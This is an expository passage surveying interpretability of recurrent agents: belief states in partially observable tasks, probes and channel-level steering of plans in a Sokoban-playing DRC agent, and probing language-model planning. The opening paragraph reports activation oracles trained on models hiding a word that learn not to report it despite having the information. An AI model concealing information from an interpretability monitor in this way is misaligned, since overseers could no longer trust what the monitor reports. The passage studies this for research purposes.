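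An oracle can also learn not to report information it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. In the clearest case, a general oracle named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, and oracles trained on models hiding other words named it 71 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding that same word named it 35 per cent of the time. A linear probe could still find the word inside these oracles, so the information had reached them.

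The wording of the question also matters. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that an oracle reading the same activations was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer a model was going to give, and in 7 of 16 when asked what the model was recommending. It concludes that a negative result means little unless the same wording has worked in a case where the answer is known to be present. In the room experiment, the agent trained on the answers partly provides this check, since it shows which types of question the decoder can answer when the state contains the information.

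### A belief about two rooms

Das and colleagues chose questions that are natural for people. Another approach is to start from what an agent needs to act as well as possible. In a partially observable environment, this is the belief state, the probability of each possible state of the world given the agent's history.

Suppose a cat is in the left or right room with equal probability, and an agent hears sounds that come from the correct side 80 per cent of the time. Between sounds, the cat changes rooms with a probability of 10 per cent. If the agent hears two sounds from the left, its belief that the cat is there changes as follows:

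```
first sound:         0.8 × 0.50 / (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 0.80
the cat may move:    0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20                = 0.74
second sound:        0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26) = 0.92
```

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief drops to 0.42. It falls below one half because the first sound is older and the cat may have moved since.

The agent can now forget the sounds and keep only its belief. Two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action, and each new belief depends only on the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation. A recurrent network updates its hidden state from the same kinds of input, so it could in principle learn to compute beliefs. Computing them exactly requires knowing how the world works, which the network has to learn from experience.

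### Do hidden states come to match beliefs?

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested this with LSTMs, GRUs and three other gated networks in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. They trained the networks to estimate the future reward of each action, without giving them any information about beliefs. In environments with known rules, the researchers could compare the hidden state at every step with the correct belief, which they either computed exactly or approximated with a large set of sampled guesses.

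They measured the match by the mutual information between the state h and the belief b. To estimate it, they trained a further network T to give high scores to true pairs of state and belief, and low scores to pairs they had shuffled:

```
I(h; b) ≥ average of T(true pairs) − ln(average of e^T(shuffled pairs))
```

The result is a lower bound, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. Like a probe's score, the estimate depends partly on how easily a network can find the relationship.

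In the T-maze, the memory test with a cue at the start of a corridor, mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a linear correlation of 0.82 for a corridor of length 50. In the other four environments, which included a longer maze and a foggy mountain where the agent senses only its approximate altitude, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60. In both mazes without random movement, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum reward.

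The choice at the junction requires far fewer than the 5 bits. The shorter maze has 51 positions and two possible locations for the treasure, so a perfect state contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, of which 5.67 concern position and one concerns the treasure. An agent could follow the best route by remembering only the treasure's location and walking until it sees the junction. But these networks had to predict discounted reward, which rises by about 2 per cent with each step towards the treasure, so tracking position would improve their predictions. Because position accounts for 5.67 bits, a network could exceed 5 bits without remembering the cue.

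The correlation does not prove that better beliefs caused the higher rewards, since both improve with training. The agent's behaviour can also affect the measurement, because an agent that stays near the entrance has only a few different beliefs, which limits the mutual information. To check this, Lambrechts and colleagues ran trained GRUs on histories collected with various amounts of random action. Mutual information rose during training even when all the actions were random, so changes in behaviour cannot explain the whole increase.

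They then added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the GRU's state carried more and more information about the relevant part of the belief and less and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, however, the state still held more information about them than about the maze, because there was so much more to know about them. The other networks mostly followed the same pattern, except for the bistable recurrent cell, which did not discard the irrelevant information in the T-maze and performed badly when there were four such variables.

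This selective forgetting fits *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), which shows theoretically that an agent's memory must retain any information about its environment that affects its decisions. This result does not guarantee that a probe of the memory can decode all the rules by which the environment changes.

Training on prediction alone can also produce belief states that are easy to read. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from sources with a hidden state. A linear map with an added constant recovered the correct beliefs from the trained networks' activations, but the error was high for networks with random weights. Predicting one step ahead was enough here, unlike in the simulated city, probably because recent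 symbols from these sources leave much of the next one uncertain, so a better belief about the hidden state improves the prediction.

### Building the belief into the state

Instead of hoping that a network will learn beliefs, a designer can reserve part of its state for them. Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proposes this for RWKV, a recurrent architecture for language models whose state has a fixed size. The agent's policy reads two quantities from the recurrent state:

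```
b_t = (μ_t, Σ_t)
```

Here μ_t is an estimate of what the agent is trying to find out, and Σ_t is its uncertainty. Both come from running totals that the network updates linearly.

In the test task, each episode has a hidden label, −1 or +1, and the agent receives this label plus random noise at every step. The amount of noise is also hidden and varies between episodes. The agent can guess the label, for a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong, or wait for another observation, for a reward of −0.05. Xiao compared the design with a recurrent agent with an ordinary summary state and an agent with no memory. The figures are average rewards over three training runs.

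| Agent | Normal noise | Noisiest normal episodes | More noise than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.630 |
| Ordinary recurrent state | 0.924 | 0.820 | 0.643 |
| Belief state | 0.919 | 0.822 | 0.650 |

The belief-state agent scored slightly higher when the noise was high, but the differences between the two recurrent agents are smaller than the reported margins of error. In the last column, the scores are 0.650 ± 0.015 and 0.643 ± 0.011. The agent without memory was not far behind, so the task is a weak test of memory. That agent can wait for an observation that is clearly positive or negative.

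The task also suits the design unusually well because the label never changes, so the number of observations, their average and their spread are enough to compute the exact belief. Two more elaborate versions did no better at the higher noise level. One used uncertainty to control what the agent remembered, and the other learned from the correct beliefs during training. Xiao presents the experiment as a pilot, and it used a simplified recurrent network rather than a full RWKV model.

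A hidden state that changes over time would be harder to track with linear updates. In the two-room example, the only nonlinear step is the division that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without it, the two numbers would keep the right ratio but shrink with every sound, and after 100 sounds their sum would be less than a trillionth. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) concludes that linear recurrent networks probably cannot maintain a stable belief unless they add such a step or the environment often reveals its full state.

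An average and a measure of uncertainty can also leave out information the agent needs to choose a direction. If a target is at −1 with probability 0.8 and at +4 with probability 0.2, its position has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Both stay the same if the target is at +1 with probability 0.8 and at −4 with probability 0.2, although the agent should now go the other way.

In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by representing the agent's belief as a set of weighted guesses, called particles. An explicit belief also makes failures easier to investigate, because engineers can check whether the belief was wrong or the agent chose badly despite a good belief. But the program that updates the particles needs a model of how the world changes and how the sensors work.

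The policy network still needs the particles as a single vector, so the researchers compared ways of producing one on eight tasks. In one task, the agent had to identify a hidden whole number from noisy clues that were odd if the number was odd and even if it was even. With an attention-based encoder that learned only from reward, the agent succeeded in 22 per cent of episodes. Training the encoder first to reconstruct the particles raised this to 62 per cent, and training it first to predict the probability of each number raised it to 87 per cent.

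The same reconstruction training helped little in two tasks where the agent had to compare clusters of particles to find the right person to rescue. When the agent had to search for a moving target, first training the encoder to predict the answer, the target's position, sometimes reduced success. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to replacing the belief with a single position, which discards the uncertainty the agent needs to decide where to look.

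## Plans in the hidden state of a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The whole board is visible at every step, so an agent doesn't need memory to know where things are. A recurrent agent can instead use its hidden state to plan. Researchers have detected such plans with probes and traced them to individual weights.

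The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 grid inside the outer walls. The agent gets 10 points for completing a level, 1 point for each box it puts on a target, and a small penalty for every step.

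### A state laid out like the board

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC, or deep repeated ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state has a separate vector for each square of the board. The version called DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. In outline, every layer repeats this update:

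```
state at (x, y), tick n = f( board near (x, y),
                             same layer near (x, y), tick n − 1,
                             layer below near (x, y), tick n )
```

The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's state from the previous tick. The function f uses the same weights for every square and reads the state only at that square and its eight neighbours. Detailed information therefore travels one square per update, with nine updates per move, although each layer also receives a rough summary of the whole board. In each layer, the hidden state has 32 numbers per square. Each of these numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel.

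The agent is model-free, meaning it learns from rewards alone and has no built-in game rules or search procedure. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of test levels. A similar network of ordinary LSTMs, whose state has no grid layout, solved 74 per cent. When Guez and colleagues made trained DRC networks wait up to ten steps before their first move, success on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent, but an ordinary LSTM did not benefit. An agent that plans should gain from extra time, but this result does not show what the state contains.

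### Reading future moves from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of linear probe on a DRC(3,3) agent. For any square, one kind predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the other predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both can also predict "never". The smallest probes take as input only the 32 numbers of one layer's cell state at that square. The baseline probes take as input the contents of the same part of the board.

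Most squares have the label "never", so accuracy would be misleading. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it predicts that label. The table shows the F1 score for the middle layer, averaged over the five labels. A perfect score is 1.

| Prediction | State, one square | Board, one square | State, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
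|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The baselines are weak because nine squares contain too little information to solve a level. But the probe of the hidden state is also limited to one square, so the network must have gathered information from the rest of the board and stored the result at that square. The scores also rose during training, so random weights alone do not explain them.

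The researchers also tried to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire cell state. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than a baseline that saw the whole board. The state seems to record what will happen at each place rather than at each time.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes on another DRC(3,3) agent and tested them on the hardest levels. The F1 score was 0.86 for boxes and 0.72 for the agent's own movements. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

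### What the agent does with extra time

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 ticks to compute. The probes' scores rose over these ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did. On boards designed to make the process visible, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one case, the first plan would have pushed a box into a corridor that the agent needed to pass through. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that kept the corridor open.

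In the 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, making the agent wait six steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent, while waits of more than 16 steps slightly reduced it. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait. Waiting apparently lets the plan develop before the agent makes a mistake it cannot undo.

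The agent also creates such delays itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Most of these cycles start within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers retrained the agent with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the cycles with waiting.

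The decoded plan's F1 score improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at comparable times outside them. Part of this difference may arise because the plans were worse when cycles began (51 per cent, compared with 68) and so had more room to improve.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) tested a related design that runs through its layers only once per move. With the smallest computing budget, the best recurrent network had four layers and earned more reward than the best non-recurrent network, which had eight. This fits the idea that a plan can continue to develop from one move to the next, but the comparison measures reward, so it does not show that the state carried between moves holds a plan.

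### Writing a different route into the state

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the decoded plan by changing that plan, much as other researchers had used probes to correct grammatical number in a language model. They rotated and reflected 25 designs to make 200 levels, each with a short route and a long one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads into it. The agent had to work out the rest of that route itself.

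An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates as percentages, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors also worked in up to a third of cases, probably because anything that disrupts the short route leaves only the long one. Their success varied greatly between sets. The probes' vectors still did far better in most comparisons, and in the examples Bush and colleagues decoded, the plan itself changed to the long route.

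A further test used the same method to help the agent solve 200 other levels, in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor it needs later. The agent solved none of them without extra time, but most of them when it could wait before moving. Writing the right direction into the hidden state could let it solve levels without waiting, although the best layer for this depended on whether the researchers changed the plan for the agent or for the box.

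Taufeeque and colleagues set themselves a harder test in 2024, with single moves on difficult standard levels. They made the smallest change to the state h that raises the probe's score for a new direction to a chosen value α:

```
h_new = h + max(0, α − p · h) p / |p|²
```

Here p is the probe's weight vector for that direction. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The box moved in the new direction in 49 per cent of cases. Many of the failures were moves that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure was 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own direction, the two figures were 7 and 21 per cent.

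This result probably differs from the 90 per cent or more for the agent's route in the other study because the tests were different. Bush and colleagues blocked a whole route at every step and left an easy alternative, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square and left the rest of the plan in place. Once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

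### Channels that carry the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means that a box will leave that square in the direction that channel represents. Another 10 do the same for the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

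Reading the channels still takes some preparation. Many of the maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers used linear regression to find each shift. They also knew from the earlier probes what to look for.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. This division matters when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The direction of the second push stays in a long-term channel at first, because the short-term channel for the first direction helps keep a gate closed in the short-term channel for the second. When the first push is complete, the gate opens and the second direction moves into its short-term channel.

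To test whether the agent relies on its stored plan, the researchers erased what selected channels carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. The agent therefore relies on its stored plan even though it can see the whole board.

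The plan persists mostly because each update reads it from the hidden state h and writes it again. The number units in language-model LSTMs instead keep a value while the forget gate stays near 1. Holding the DRC's forget gates at their average values at the start of each step lowered success by only 2.7 per cent, while doing the same to h left no level solved.

The researchers also set channels directly to make the agent choose another action. They used the same scoring method as for the probes, which scored 82.5 and 21 per cent.

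| What the researchers changed | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3 |
| Box probe | 82.5 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 |
| Agent probe | 20.7 |
| Next-action channels, before and after pooling | 98.9 and 99.7 |

The paper concludes that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap supports this for the agent's movements, but for boxes it barely exceeds the margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points). The next-action channels score highest partly because they come just before the output, so their scores are weak evidence of planning. The agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the test also included cases where it was.

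### A route on a small board

A box at B has to reach the target at T, and the agent can walk anywhere around it:

```
B . .
. . .
. . T
```

One route goes down twice and then right twice. In idealised path channels, it looks like this:

```
"down" channel      "right" channel
   1 0 0               0 0 0
   1 0 0               0 0 0
   0 0 0               1 1 0
```

The network starts the route from both ends. It activates "down" and "right" on the box's square. It also activates "right" on the square to the left of the target and "down" on the square above the target, because a box pushed that way from either square would land on the target.

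The network then lengthens these pieces with plan extension kernels, which are small grids of weights applied around every square. One kernel copies "down" from a square to the square below, so the route grows from the top left to the middle left. Another copies "right" from a square to its left-hand neighbour, so the other end grows from the bottom middle to the bottom left. The two ends meet, since a push down from the middle left lands on the bottom left. A turn kernel supports the join by activating "right" on the square below a "down". The turn kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so routes tend to turn only when they cannot continue straight.

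Meanwhile, the same process builds the route that goes right first and then down. The box's square now has both "down" and "right" active, and the box can move only one way. The network resolves this with negative weights between short-term channels for different directions. With invented weights, the competition could be:

```
new down  = 1.6 × down  − right
new right = 1.4 × right − down      (negative results become 0)
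```

If both start at 0.5, "down" falls to 0.30 and then 0.28, while the other direction falls to 0.20 and then 0. With the other direction at 0, "down" recovers to 0.45 and then 0.72. The trained network also has a slightly stronger self-connection for "down". On a board with two equally good routes, both appeared in its channels before the first move, but only the "down" route remained active by the second. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes remained active.

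The same kernels can also undo a route. If a wall occupied the bottom-left corner, the path channels would receive a negative value there. The kernels would pass it back up the left-hand column and weaken "down" on the box's square, so the other route could replace this one. On a larger test board, the researchers changed the negative values at a wall to positive ones, and the planned route then ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the route from weakening in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

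### First to connect, or shortest?

On most boards, the network chooses the shorter route because its ends meet sooner. To separate the effect of length from that of connecting first, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore chooses the route that connects first, although its training reward penalises every extra step.

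In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan with a probe, so they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense. The 2025 paper shows that the network has competing routes and a way of choosing between them, and it compares the path channels to a value function. In their slides for the paper, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque and colleagues call them "sort of a value function". The slides' wording fits the evidence better, because the network compares how strongly routes have developed but does not seem to add up their costs.

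The account also explains why the agent can fail on boards much larger than the 10 by 10 boards, including outer walls, that it trained on. On the larger boards, the values along a route fade before its ends meet. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved simple zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15 without the change. Larger multipliers could trap a route in a loop.

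Four other DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random weights, had similar channels and extension kernels. The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to the board sometimes changes the plan.

### Why this state was readable

The grid layout makes the agent's plans much easier to probe. A researcher looking for the plan for a square knows which 32 numbers per layer to read. Because the network applies the same weights everywhere, one probe works for every square, and each board supplies 64 training examples. The 106,600 recorded steps that Bush and colleagues used for training gave about 6.8 million examples for a probe with 160 weights. The game also has only four moves, each affecting neighbouring squares, so a few maps of directions can easily represent a plan.

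Plans do not require recurrence, since both groups also found them in a ResNet, a non-recurrent network that keeps the grid layout. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project that led to the Sokoban work, only needed to plot the network's output after each step as a picture of the maze. The pictures showed dead ends filling up until only the path remained.

A better test would be to look for plans in an ordinary LSTM that plays Sokoban equally well. The one that Guez and colleagues trained played much worse and did not benefit from waiting, so a failed probe there could mean it had no plan. Converting an agent into a finite-state machine, as researchers did for Atari games, does not depend on a grid, but Sokoban has too many possible boards for a complete list of states to be practical.

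Even with a grid, someone has to choose what to look for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms plans. The teams had no access to the internet or the published results. They recovered an average of 8.3 of 11 findings from the study by Bush and colleagues, mostly those about probing. They had more trouble with interventions and missed that the agent's plans grow from both ends.

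The underlying language models may have been trained on the paper, but other research systems built on models from the same companies recovered at most 19 per cent of the findings. Du and Chung attribute these low rates partly to poor early choices of what to probe for.

Language models have no board on which to base such a choice. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) also points out that the Sokoban networks were trained on a planning task, unlike pretrained language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict later tokens from a language model's activations. It reports that signs of planning appear only in certain tasks and not in ordinary text, which served as a negative control.

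*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the upcoming actions of GPT-OSS-20B, which was acting as an agent with four possible moves. The best probe predicted the next move with 66 per cent accuracy, but the best scores for whole sequences were 7.3 per cent for five moves and 3.8 per cent for seven. These figures exaggerate the decline in accuracy on individual moves, because one wrong move makes the whole sequence wrong. A probe that got each move right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would score about 8 per cent for five moves and 3 per cent for seven.

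The Sokoban probes had an easier task, since they predicted what would happen on a given square but not when. Probes that predicted the action a given number of steps ahead did poorly on the Sokoban agent too, although its hidden state contained a detailed plan.
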